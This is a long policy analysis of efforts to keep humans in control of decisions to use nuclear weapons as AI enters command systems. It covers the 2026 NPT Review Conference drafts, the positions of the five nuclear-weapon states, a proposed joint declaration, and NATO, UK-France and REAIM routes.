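They seem to have got what they wanted in revision 1. According to *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial and unverified comparison of the first two drafts, the new text called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". The comparison's quotations match the fragments published by the United Nations and the Arms Control Association, so it is probably accurate.

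If so, the states that asked for stronger language got a clearer but narrower rule. Revision 1 contained only the narrow rule, although France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already accepted the wide one. According to the same comparison, revision 1 also welcomed the statements that the nuclear-weapon states had made on the subject. The conference was asking the five states to do little more than endorse what they had already said.

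The other half of the paragraph might have had more practical effect. According to the unofficial comparison, it was a request for members to hold "transparent and evidence-based discussions" and work towards agreed measures against the risks of new technology. Those discussions could have covered what human control means in practice.

In revision 3 this became one item in a list of subjects that states might discuss. The new phrase does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command, so a government could satisfy it by holding a seminar on drones.

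### Who opposed it

Support for the language was broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reports that Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) backed some version of it. Cambodia told the conference that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

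Sethi and Samudra also report that Russia objected, calling the reference unnecessary, and that the text then disappeared. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia "alone" had opposed the language in earlier drafts, but no other source appears to confirm that Russia was alone. Sethi and Samudra do not say whether other states objected, and Elbahtimy refers to unnamed "states" that were reluctant to accept binding constraints on military AI.

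The public record does not show whether Russia alone objected to the text on human control. That text was paragraph 60 in revision 1, and observers had to leave when members had reached about paragraph 14 of revision 2. When the meeting reopened to observers with revision 3, the text was gone. Russia's objection is reasonably well established, but the claim that it was alone rests on one article.

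Sethi and Samudra go further and conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group would rather leave the matter unsettled, so that they can trade a promise of human responsibility for something else later. They offer little evidence for this, since they name only one objector. The United States said at the end that it had been ready to join revision 4, but this shows only that it could accept a document without the sentence.

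The general weakening of the draft explains the loss of the language on human control at least as well. Between revisions 2 and 3, Viet cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, looking for a text that nobody would refuse. The passage on reducing nuclear risks became vaguer. Revision 2 had urged the five to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", but revision 3 asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". Lower alert levels and agreements to exchange data were dropped along with human control. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five worked together to remove commitments to specific action, above all on the number and role of their weapons. They do not list human control among the joint targets, but when so much was being cut, one determined objection may have been enough to remove it.

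### Why the conference failed

A dispute over Iran ended the conference. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international inspection. The United States wanted the document to criticise Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wanted it to criticise the attacks. The zero draft somewhat criticised both, and each government objected to the criticism of its own actions.

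Viet tried several versions of the passage on Iran. By the last draft, only one line was left, which said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran, and that Iran refused to accept this and also complained that the criticism of the attacks was gone. Two other paragraphs, on North Korea's weapons and on the Zaporizhzhia plant, had already been removed, apparently to satisfy Russia.

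On 22 May Viet decided not to put the draft to the members. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage. Viet said that no state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was no consensus and had not asked the members for a decision. He called the draft's line on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse, but also mentioned difficulties in other sections.

Observers disagree about how close the conference came to agreement. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks Viet's early draft and calm manner brought the members remarkably close. Sethi and Samudra think the treaty's problems are structural and that the Iranian paragraph was a convenient excuse. On either account, AI did not cause the failure. Viet had removed the disputed sentence about it a day before the end, but members still did not agree on the document.

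### Would AI have made things worse?

Lindsay Rand, a nuclear policy researcher, has objected that raising AI could burden talks that are already in trouble. The worry is reasonable, because a Review Conference lasts four weeks and every new subject takes up some of that time. States have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so a paragraph on AI could start a long argument. It would also give a government that wants the conference to fail one more thing to reject.

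The 2026 conference gives this worry only limited support. The talks were certainly in trouble, but AI did not cause it, and the paragraph drew support from states that agreed on little else. Nor did it produce any public deadlock over definitions. (What it cost in the closed sessions is unknown.)

Trouble in the talks sank the text on AI, which is closer to the reverse of what Rand feared. An American delegate called several elements of the text on nuclear testing "problematic", and the United States tried to remove language supporting the test-ban treaty. That language survived to the final draft because a vast majority of members defended it. The language on human control also had wide support and, as far as anyone has shown, faced one open opponent.

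One likely reason for the difference is that earlier conferences had endorsed the test ban by consensus, so deleting it would have been a visible retreat, while human control had no such history. A president who has to halve a document in four days will find it easier to drop a new idea than an existing commitment. This is a real drawback of bringing a new subject to a conference in crisis, though it mostly affects the new subject itself.

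Sanaa Alvira has proposed a gentler approach, in which members would begin with technical uses of AI such as safeguards. Safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. AI could help inspectors find what deserves a closer look in the large amounts of data they review. Such uses threaten no government's command system. The European Leadership Network (2026) also approached new technology from the civilian side, placing an essay by Bailey Schiff and Diya Ashtakala, *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, under cooperation on peaceful uses in its collection for the conference.

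The 2026 conference offers some evidence in the proposal's favor. Most members praised the passages on the IAEA and on peaceful nuclear technology. The only phrase on emerging technologies that remained was the vaguest one, which suggests that members will accept a modest first step more readily than a rule.

But safeguards were a contentious subject that year because the United States and Iran were fighting over Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement. A paragraph on AI for inspectors would have raised the question of whose facilities the software would examine, and Tehran had little reason to welcome it. It would have been easier to agree on a paragraph about AI in medicine, agriculture or reactor safety.

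A larger difficulty is that members could agree on how the IAEA should use AI and be no closer to agreeing on what a missile-warning officer may leave to it. Suppose the agency required inspectors to examine the original camera footage before acting on a software alert. Members would then have a working example of human control, with evidence of how often inspectors overruled the software. A conference could apply that example to nuclear command, but only if someone had set out to collect the evidence for that purpose. Alvira's idea is a sensible first step, but using it as a substitute for talks on nuclear command would leave the main question unresolved.

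### What members can do before 2031

The members agreed to hold the next preparatory session in 2028 and the next Review Conference in New York in 2031. If they follow the usual pattern, they will also hold preparatory sessions in 2029 and 2030. A consensus rule on AI through this forum is therefore at least four years away, and much new command software could enter service by then.

However, most of what the conference does between final documents needs no consensus. The simplest step is for one of the five nuclear-weapon states to use its national report. It could state which functions in its command system it reserves for people, define human control in its own words and explain how it tests whether officers can overrule a machine in practice. No other state would have to agree, but other members would have only the government's word for what it reported.

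Revision 3 of the draft would have set aside a session at each Review Conference for each of the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss its report, with the UN disarmament office collecting questions in advance. Elbahtimy describes this as the most concrete item in the draft and says the five had been reluctant to accept it. On the last day, the United States proposed saving the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it and China objected to picking out one part of a package, so it failed as well.

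Governments can answer such questions voluntarily. Britain or France could invite written questions on AI before the 2028 session and publish its replies, which would put some pressure on the United States, Russia and China to explain why they had not done the same.

Working papers could help produce a better text in 2031. The 2026 drafts switched between control over "weapons" and control over "decisions", and no one publicly explained the difference. A group such as Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland could submit a paper in 2028 that sets out the narrow and wide rules side by side, and ask every member which it accepts. Russia would find it harder to repeat its complaint that a reference was unnecessary when asked about its own practice.

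Joint statements show how much support a proposal has. Japan's joint statement on disarmament education had 94 supporters before the 2026 conference and 116 during it, though the conference collapsed. A statement on human control could gain supporters in the same way from one session to the next, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states could sign it without waiting for the others. France, the United Kingdom and the United States already issue joint statements at these meetings. On 21 May 2026, the day the human-control language was removed, they released one calling for talks among the five and better monitoring of nuclear tests.

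A rule on AI would need the members' agreement whether it appeared in the final document or in a separate decision. Some people doubt that the final document deserves so much attention. Vladimir Orlov, in remarks the PIR Center (2026) in Moscow published after a seminar with the head of the Russian delegation, points out that the most successful conference, in 1995, had no final document. It made the treaty permanent by a separate decision. The example is fair, but in 2026 Russia itself refused the separate decision on offer, so supporters of a rule on AI cannot count on the same governments accepting it in that form.

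A side agreement avoids that obstacle because only the states that join have to consent. The Arms Control Association has suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states begin negotiating a binding declaration on human control over nuclear use, together with practices for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and other military systems. They could present the result at a preparatory session, where the other members could question or welcome it but not veto it.

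## The case for agreement among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states first

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States could negotiate a declaration on human control among themselves before anyone takes the subject back to a larger forum. They could do this in the P5 process, their existing series of private talks.

The first argument for starting with these five states is that only the governments that run nuclear command systems can carry out a rule. No one else knows what is in those systems or can remove anything from them. Even supporters of the UN route accept this. Australia, which voted for Mexico's resolution, described the nuclear-weapon states as "ultimately responsible for managing these risks", according to UN Transcripts.

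At the same meeting, Russia made a similar point more bluntly about a proposed UN group of experts on verifying disarmament. Its delegate said that Russia would not take part, that nothing the group wrote without Russian experts would carry authority in Moscow, and that negotiators would have to start over. A UN definition of human control written over Russia's objections would probably carry no authority in Moscow either.

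Supporters also expect officials to speak somewhat more freely in private. A government that publicly explains which parts of its warning system run on software tells its adversaries where to attack. Private talks also let officials suggest wording without committing anyone to it.

There is some evidence that people from all five countries can discuss the subject. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes confidential dialogues that the European Leadership Network, a research group, held among experts from the five. At one workshop, participants played through two crises in which one side believed that its adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools. Saltini concluded that all five states see value in AI for early warning and decision support and accept the idea of a human in the loop, though it was unclear how far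 they meant the same thing by it. But the participants were analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from industry, and serving officials with secrets to protect may be less forthcoming.

Finally, a joint text would influence talks in larger forums. Diplomats there like to borrow language that nuclear-armed states have already accepted, as Mexico did in its resolution. If Russia had agreed to a sentence on human control with the other four in 2025, it would have found it harder to call one unnecessary at the NPT conference a year later.

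### The P5 process and its October 2026 meeting

The five states' talks grew out of a British proposal in 2008 that they discuss how to verify disarmament, and their officials first met in London in 2009. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) dates the continuing talks from 2010. The five meet infrequently, under a rotating chair. Governments sometimes send deputy ministers and sometimes technical experts, but heads of state have never taken part.

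In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball finds that talks among the five have produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament in more than 15 years. One of their few joint publications is a 2015 glossary of nuclear terms, for which China led the work. Though disappointing as disarmament, the glossary is a useful precedent for AI. Russia complains that states have no shared understanding of "human control", and the glossary shows that the five can at least agree on definitions.

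France chaired the latest meeting, held in New York in the week of 5 October 2026 on the sidelines of the First Committee. The governments did not announce it, but diplomats told the Arms Control Association about it on condition of anonymity. None of the five has said publicly what the officials discussed.

Nothing public shows that AI was on the agenda. In April the French foreign minister had listed the subjects France wanted the five to take up that year: reducing strategic risks, a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons, the test-ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability. AI could fit under the first or the last, but the minister did not mention it.

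Events that same week also showed how little goodwill there was. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated at a public UN event the charge that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020, and accused Russia of secret tests as well. Several diplomats called the presentation "confrontational". The same governments take part in the private talks and presumably remember these accusations there, although the episode could also be read as a reason to keep the talks private.

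The process has outlasted better-known channels. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China did not follow up a November 2023 meeting with the United States on nuclear arms control, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Officials of all five states were still meeting in October 2026. The process may have survived because it requires so little of its members, in which case it might not survive a serious negotiation.

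### What Russia has said

In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders (the Arms Control Association quotes a machine translation). In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for a decision to use force.

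Russia rejects much of the vocabulary that other governments use. In its 2024 comments, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. It objected in the same way to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to the engineering terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

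The complaint about "meaningful" is fair, since a government can call almost any arrangement meaningful. But a rule about the software that assesses a missile warning needs a standard for when that software is good enough and when an officer can understand its output, and the engineering terms are the usual words for such a standard. A government that refuses all of them can still sign the narrow rule that only humans decide on nuclear use, but it would have trouble signing anything precise about the steps before that decision.

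Russia prefers a smaller forum, but not necessarily one limited to the five. Its delegate in the First Committee referred to states "possessing nuclear weapons potential", which taken literally includes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Russia also wants AI treated as one part of strategic stability, a term that in Russian usage also covers missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. It might therefore not be satisfied with talks on AI alone, and talks covering all these subjects could take years to produce any agreed text.

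Still, Russia voted against the UN text and objected to the NPT one. It has not publicly refused a statement by the five.

### What China has said

China's fullest recent statement is a white paper on arms control from November 2025. It calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. That passage does not single out nuclear weapons. A Chinese position paper from 2021 was also about military AI in general. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that the position paper proposed that each state set up a mechanism to hold people accountable, and declared that no one should use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony.

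On nuclear weapons, China accepted the narrow rule in its 2024 joint affirmation with the United States. It has not accepted the wide rule, which also covers the steps before and after the decision. China attended the 2024 summit in South Korea but did not endorse its Blueprint for Action, which contains the wide rule, and it abstained on the UN resolution. China may have had reasons other than the wide rule in each case, but a drafter should assume that it will sign a sentence about the decision and resist one about the whole command system.

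Disarmament is the larger obstacle. China says the states with the largest arsenals must first make substantial cuts, which would create the conditions for the others to join. It also refuses to be counted with those states. In 2025 China objected to a Japanese draft resolution because it referred to "the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals", which China's delegate called a tool for "a certain nuclear superpower" to shirk its own duties.

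A statement on human control avoids much of this. It sets no limit on warheads, so no state has to make cuts first. Talks among the five also include Britain and France, whose arsenals are smaller than China's, so China does not have to appear as the third superpower. China's position may also be softening, although the evidence is weak. The Arms Control Association noticed that President Xi Jinping did not repeat the demand for prior cuts in one set of remarks, for the meeting with the Russian and American presidents in Shenzhen in November 2026.

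Two difficulties would remain, both involving China. China has long asked the other four for a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It might want that promise in any joint text, and the three NATO states would refuse. China also opposes uniform transparency standards because, in its view, countries differ in the size of their forces and in their security, so each should decide what to disclose. It could therefore sign a statement on human control but decline to explain how it puts the statement into practice.

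### A sentence all five could sign

The latest public wordings are closer together than the votes in New York suggest, but they are not interchangeable.

| State | Recent wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility"; weapons systems stay "under human control" (2025) | Military AI in general |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (2026) | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
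| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | The decision and the actions around it |
| France and the United Kingdom | "Human control and involvement" for all critical actions (2022) | The decision and the actions around it |

Every one of these governments could sign the following sentence without changing its stated policy:

> Human beings will make any decision to use our nuclear weapons, and will bear responsibility for it.

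The first half is the narrow rule, which China and the United States have jointly affirmed and which follows from the British and French commitment. It leaves out the word "control" because Russia has complained about it. The second half comes from Russia and China, whose statements centre on responsibility. They are more likely to sign a text that includes some of their own words.

The wordings differ on everything that happens before and after the decision. The three NATO states have promised to keep humans in control of the actions that inform a leader, which should include judging whether a warning is real. Russia's phrase covers a broad subject but is loose about the human role, since a person can play a "decisive" part in a process that software mostly runs. The Chinese white paper covers unauthorised actions, such as a weapon that fires without orders. An authorised order that a president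 gives because software has misread a radar track is a different problem, which the proposed sentence does not address.

A joint text could also weaken promises already made. If France, Britain and the United States sign the narrow rule, a later government in any of the three could present it as the agreed international standard and let the wider promise lapse. The three states could guard against this, at no loss to Russia or China, by adding a clause saying that the statement does not replace any broader national commitment.

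A second sentence would add most of the practical value:

> Our officials will work out what this requires of the systems that warn of an attack and carry our orders, and will report on their progress in 2028.

The next preparatory session for the NPT Review Conference takes place that year. The sentence asks for talks and a report, not disclosure of any system, so states that have already produced a glossary together should be able to agree to it. If Russia or China refused even this, the other three would learn that the five could agree on nothing beyond the first sentence.

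### What the best-known joint sentence changed

There is a precedent for the five agreeing on a short sentence about nuclear weapons. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared at their summit in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The sentence gave two governments that distrusted each other a common starting point, though it should not be credited with the treaty, because both men wanted reductions anyway.

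Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated the sentence in June 2021 and opened a dialogue on strategic stability. The leaders of all five states adopted it on 3 January 2022. The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) also calls avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their "foremost responsibilities" and affirms that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. Each state also said it intended to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use, which is where a line about AI would fit most naturally.

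Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Within days, Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness, which most Western governments took as a warning not to intervene.

Russia did not break the literal terms of the sentence, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in the war. But the leaders had also affirmed that nuclear weapons should deter aggression, and Russia was using nuclear threats to shield its own aggression. The statement was a very poor guide to how Russia would behave that spring. It also did not protect the dialogue that Biden and Putin had opened, which ended after three meetings.

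In November 2022, when many governments feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the Russian foreign ministry publicly reaffirmed the January statement, which was easy to do because the text already existed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the statement affected any decision in Moscow, and fear of the consequences is enough to explain Russian restraint.

China, Russia and the United States used the sentence again on 19 November 2026, when they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps for managing those risks or limiting their arsenals. Kimball finds the new statement weaker than the 2022 one, which at least expressed a wish to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. Governments have now repeated the same 11 words across four decades, during both disarmament and rearmament, which suggests that the words commit them to very little.

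The American government also has doubts about such texts. Its delegate told the First Committee in 2025 that the obstacle to disarmament was the refusal of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" (UN Transcripts).

A shared sentence on AI, "Human beings will make any decision", would be more practical than the older "A nuclear war cannot be won" because it describes a procedure. A general or an engineer could cite it when somebody proposes to automate a step, whereas the older sentence expresses a belief and does not require officials to do anything differently. This advantage exists only in governments that take their own declarations seriously. For other governments, the record since 1985 suggests that a shared sentence can open talks but has little effect if the talks stop.

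### The four states outside the five

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not part of the P5 process. Their absence is a serious objection to starting with the five, because the argument that those who run nuclear command systems must write the rules applies to all nine nuclear-armed states. The objection remains serious even though the five own well over nine-tenths of the world's warheads, because a false alarm between India and Pakistan could start a nuclear war in which none of the five takes part.

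The five need to go first, but other nuclear-armed states can follow. In its submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions regarding nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Both could probably accept the sentence proposed above, and neither would want to refuse it if its neighbour had accepted.

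The form of the statement would matter a good deal to India and Pakistan. Pakistan calls the NPT "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and does not consider itself bound by any of the conclusions of its conferences. India told the First Committee that its standing as a nuclear-weapon state is not "a status for others to grant". If the five issued their text as an NPT document, or as a privilege of the states the treaty recognises, both countries would have a reason to stay away unrelated to AI. The five should instead publish it as a separate declaration that any state can join by making the same promise in its own name.

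Israel is harder to include because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it cannot promise anything about how it would decide to use them. It could still endorse a general principle that humans must decide on any nuclear use, without saying whether the principle applies to Israel.

North Korea may be the country where the promise would matter most. A law it adopted in 2022 requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. "Automatically" may mean only that officers have their orders in advance, and outsiders do not know whether any machine is involved. But inviting North Korea to sign beside the five would look like recognising it as a nuclear power, a status it has sought for years and the United States has refused to grant.

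## The case for the three nuclear-armed NATO states to lead

Russia and China have shown little interest in a rule that goes beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have already promised to also keep humans in control of the steps before and after that decision. Supporters of this approach want the three to work out together what that promise requires, publish as much as they safely can, and then ask Russia and China to match it.

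The United States, the United Kingdom and France should be able to agree on limits faster than the full P5, which also includes Russia and China. The three allies can agree on a definition without explaining their warning systems to an adversary, and they can set a stricter rule than the most reluctant P5 member would accept. According to the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), the P5 talks are not "a format for negotiating substantive, binding risk reduction mechanisms".

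The European Leadership Network (2025) makes a similar case about fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. It argues that the three states have a particular responsibility to push the subject forward because they claim to be responsible nuclear powers. It suggests a joint NPT working paper and briefings for NATO allies.

The United States took a similar lead in April 2022, when it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, which scatter debris in orbit, and invited other governments to make the same promise. More than 30 did so within two years, and the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those opposed.

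The record on human control is slightly better. American officials urged Russia and China to match the promise made by the United States, Britain and France, and both have since made some statement of their own about the human role. Nobody outside the Russian and Chinese governments knows whether the Western example influenced these statements, and neither country has accepted the wide rule.

### The 2022 working paper

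France, the United Kingdom and the United States first made their shared promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper they submitted to that year's NPT Review Conference. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons. The promise is the seventh of nine steps for reducing nuclear risk that they offered for the conference to endorse.

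The words "informing and executing" make this the wide rule, though it is hard to say in practice what counts as informing. The word "critical" limits it, since each government can decide for itself which actions are critical. "Control and involvement" defines the human role loosely, since a human on the loop is certainly involved and arguably in control. The three states also introduced the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were not claiming to give anything up.

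The paper does not mention AI. This is useful because governments that cannot agree on what AI is can still agree that a person must confirm a warning, whether it came from a 1970s program or a language model. But engineers will not learn from the paper which kinds of software are too opaque for a person to control.

The three states also promised "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis, a step that gets less attention than others on the list but may matter as much. Su and colleagues think this promise and the one about human control together imply some restraint in adopting AI, as well as backup measures against accidental use. The promise about time also covers a case that the one about control misses. A government could keep a person at every step and still leave the president too little time to think if it used faster software to shorten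 the president's deadline.

### How the wording has changed

Britain published its own version shortly before the working paper, and all three governments have addressed the subject again since. The Arms Control Association has collected most of these statements.

| Text | Human role | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" | "Our nuclear weapons", "at all times" |
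| Joint working paper, July 2022 | "Human control and involvement" | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions concerning nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and stop nuclear use |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" | "Execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
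| British draft national report, March 2025 | Only the prime minister can authorise use | The use of British nuclear weapons |
| French national report for the 2026 conference | Refers back to the working paper | As in the working paper |
| US national report, 2026 | A human "in the loop" | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

The British strategy applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so ministers evidently thought such use was possible. "Political" control means that an elected leader stays in charge. This is close to the narrow rule, because a prime minister who ordered a launch because of a machine's mistaken warning would still be exercising political control.

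Britain's national report seems to have kept this idea. In a draft circulated for comment before the final *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), the government wrote that the prime minister's sole authority "ensures that political control is always maintained". Neither that passage nor the draft's list of risk-reduction measures covers the systems that inform the prime minister. Ministers have not filled this gap in Parliament. When Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked about AI in nuclear command, the defence minister Lord Coaker confirmed that research was under way and repeated that only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Lord Coaker gave no further detail, because Britain does not discuss its command arrangements, the UK Defence Journal reported.

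The American posture review was more exact than the working paper about the human role, because it put a human "in the loop", but it covered fewer decisions. The review dealt only with decisions to start or stop nuclear use, while the working paper referred to decisions "concerning" nuclear use, which could include raising the alert level or choosing targets in advance.

Congress's clause on human action is narrower than the other texts but the strictest of them within its scope. It covers only the carrying out of a president's order, not anything that informs the president. It requires a "positive" action, which means that somebody must do something, such as turn a key. An officer's failure to stop a machine would not count. A president also cannot repeal a statute alone, although Congress worded the policy with "should", which gives a court little to enforce.

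In its 2026 report, the Trump administration kept the word "informing", and with it the wide rule inherited from Joe Biden, but dropped the words "all actions critical to". The most natural reading is that the promise became looser, because a person somewhere in the process might now be enough, whereas the old wording required one at each critical step. The change could also be read as a widening, since officials can no longer exempt an action by deciding that it is not critical. Or perhaps the drafters just wanted a shorter sentence. Another NPT member could ask them why they made the change.

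The difference matters more because the Pentagon does not plan to replace the 2022 review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. But it is rewriting its guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August. That guidance could turn the promise into instructions for commanders.

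The scope of the joint commitment has not changed. France cites it unaltered, and the three states repeated it at the UN in October 2025. The national versions have narrowed a little. Britain and Congress concentrate on the leader's decision and its execution, and the American report has become vaguer about which steps need a person. None of these texts explains how officers would control software they do not understand.

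### Taking the sentence to a wider coalition

The three could also persuade friendly governments to adopt their wording, so that Russia and China would face a large group of states instead of three. The United States tried this first, in February 2023, when it presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration is a set of non-binding guidelines that any state can endorse. The first version contained the working paper's language on human control.

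DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* misread the American provision at once, describing it as keeping AI out of "any involvement in nuclear weapons employment". The text only required humans to stay involved. If a specialist news site could confuse that requirement with a ban on AI, foreign ministries could too.

Washington removed the nuclear sentence before launching the declaration internationally that November. Su and colleagues report that consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". Thirty-two states had endorsed the shorter declaration by 1 November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and 58 had done so a year later, but their endorsements included no promise about nuclear weapons.

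The sentence was reused in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague. More than 60 countries endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action. Its nuclear passage, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, matches the working paper almost word for word, with two changes. The three states had written "we will maintain" human control, which was a promise about their own forces. The summit wrote instead that it is "especially crucial to maintain" human control, which is an opinion about every country's forces. The summit also added that this was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

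Of the nuclear-armed states, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Blueprint. Pakistan is the best evidence for the coalition route because it accepted the wide rule even though it is outside the NPT, buys many of its weapons from China and would have very little warning of an Indian attack. China endorsed the first summit's more general text but not the Blueprint.

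The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was a step back. Its outcome document, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), looks ahead to artificial general intelligence and even superintelligence but never mentions nuclear weapons. The closest it comes is a general principle that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. Pathways to Action does say that it builds on the Blueprint, so it did not renounce the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons.

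Support also fell. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 countries, including Britain, France and Pakistan. The United States and China are both missing, which had not happened at either earlier summit.

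RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says the omission of the nuclear sentence is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That cannot be the whole explanation, since four of them had accepted the sentence 17 months earlier. In the meantime, an expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but the governments did not take that up either.

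Delegates at the summit also attributed the low number of signatures to tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). This is a problem for a route that depends on Washington, London and Paris acting together.

### What NATO could and could not do

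Every NATO ally except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, the alliance's committee for nuclear policy. A rule adopted there would leave out France, one of the three governments that are supposed to lead. France does sit on the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, which works by consensus. The Council could endorse the 2022 sentence as a political declaration. That would commit the 29 allies without nuclear weapons, all of which abstained on Mexico's resolution, to a clear public position.

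NATO could not enforce limits on AI in nuclear decision making, because its deterrent rests on what the UK Government calls "three separate centres of nuclear decision-making", each under national control. France guards its own especially closely. It has offered some European partners a closer arrangement called "forward deterrence", but told the 2026 Review Conference that it would not share the final decision, its planning or its execution. France is therefore unlikely to let a NATO committee write rules for those functions.

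Warning data is a more promising subject. The radar at Fylingdales in northern England sends warning data to both the United States and Britain. If Washington intends to keep a human in the loop for informing the president, that commitment has to cover the radar's British crew. NATO could write a common standard for how a trained person checks an automated alert before passing it to another ally. It already sets many technical standards, and France could adopt this one without joining the Nuclear Planning Group.

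### A British and French channel

Britain and France could also go ahead as a pair. Under the Teutates Treaty of 2010, they share information on the safety and security of their nuclear weapons, certifying their stockpiles and countering nuclear terrorism. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, they agreed that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces and set up a steering group to do so. Neither text was written for AI in command systems, but the group could compare how each country tests whether officers notice and overrule a faulty machine. It could then publish a shared definition of human control without describing either country's systems.

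Britain would give up little by accepting a strict rule. Its patrolling submarines are at several days' notice to fire, according to its draft national report, so it doesn't need software that saves seconds. For the same reason, its example may not impress Russia or the United States, which both keep the option of launching before an attack lands.

Britain and France may have to manage without much American help. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes the US secretary of state as saying in July that true arms control "has to be triparty", meaning the United States, Russia and China. The statement by those three countries' leaders in Shenzhen that November did not include Britain or France.

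### Their votes against resolution 80/23

All three governments say they are committed to the principle in Mexico's resolution, but they voted against the resolution because, they said, it undervalued the benefits of AI. A government can keep a policy and still dislike a text about it, so the votes do not prove that the commitment is insincere. But because China abstained, the three would be asking Beijing to match a standard after opposing the UN's version of it more firmly than Beijing did.

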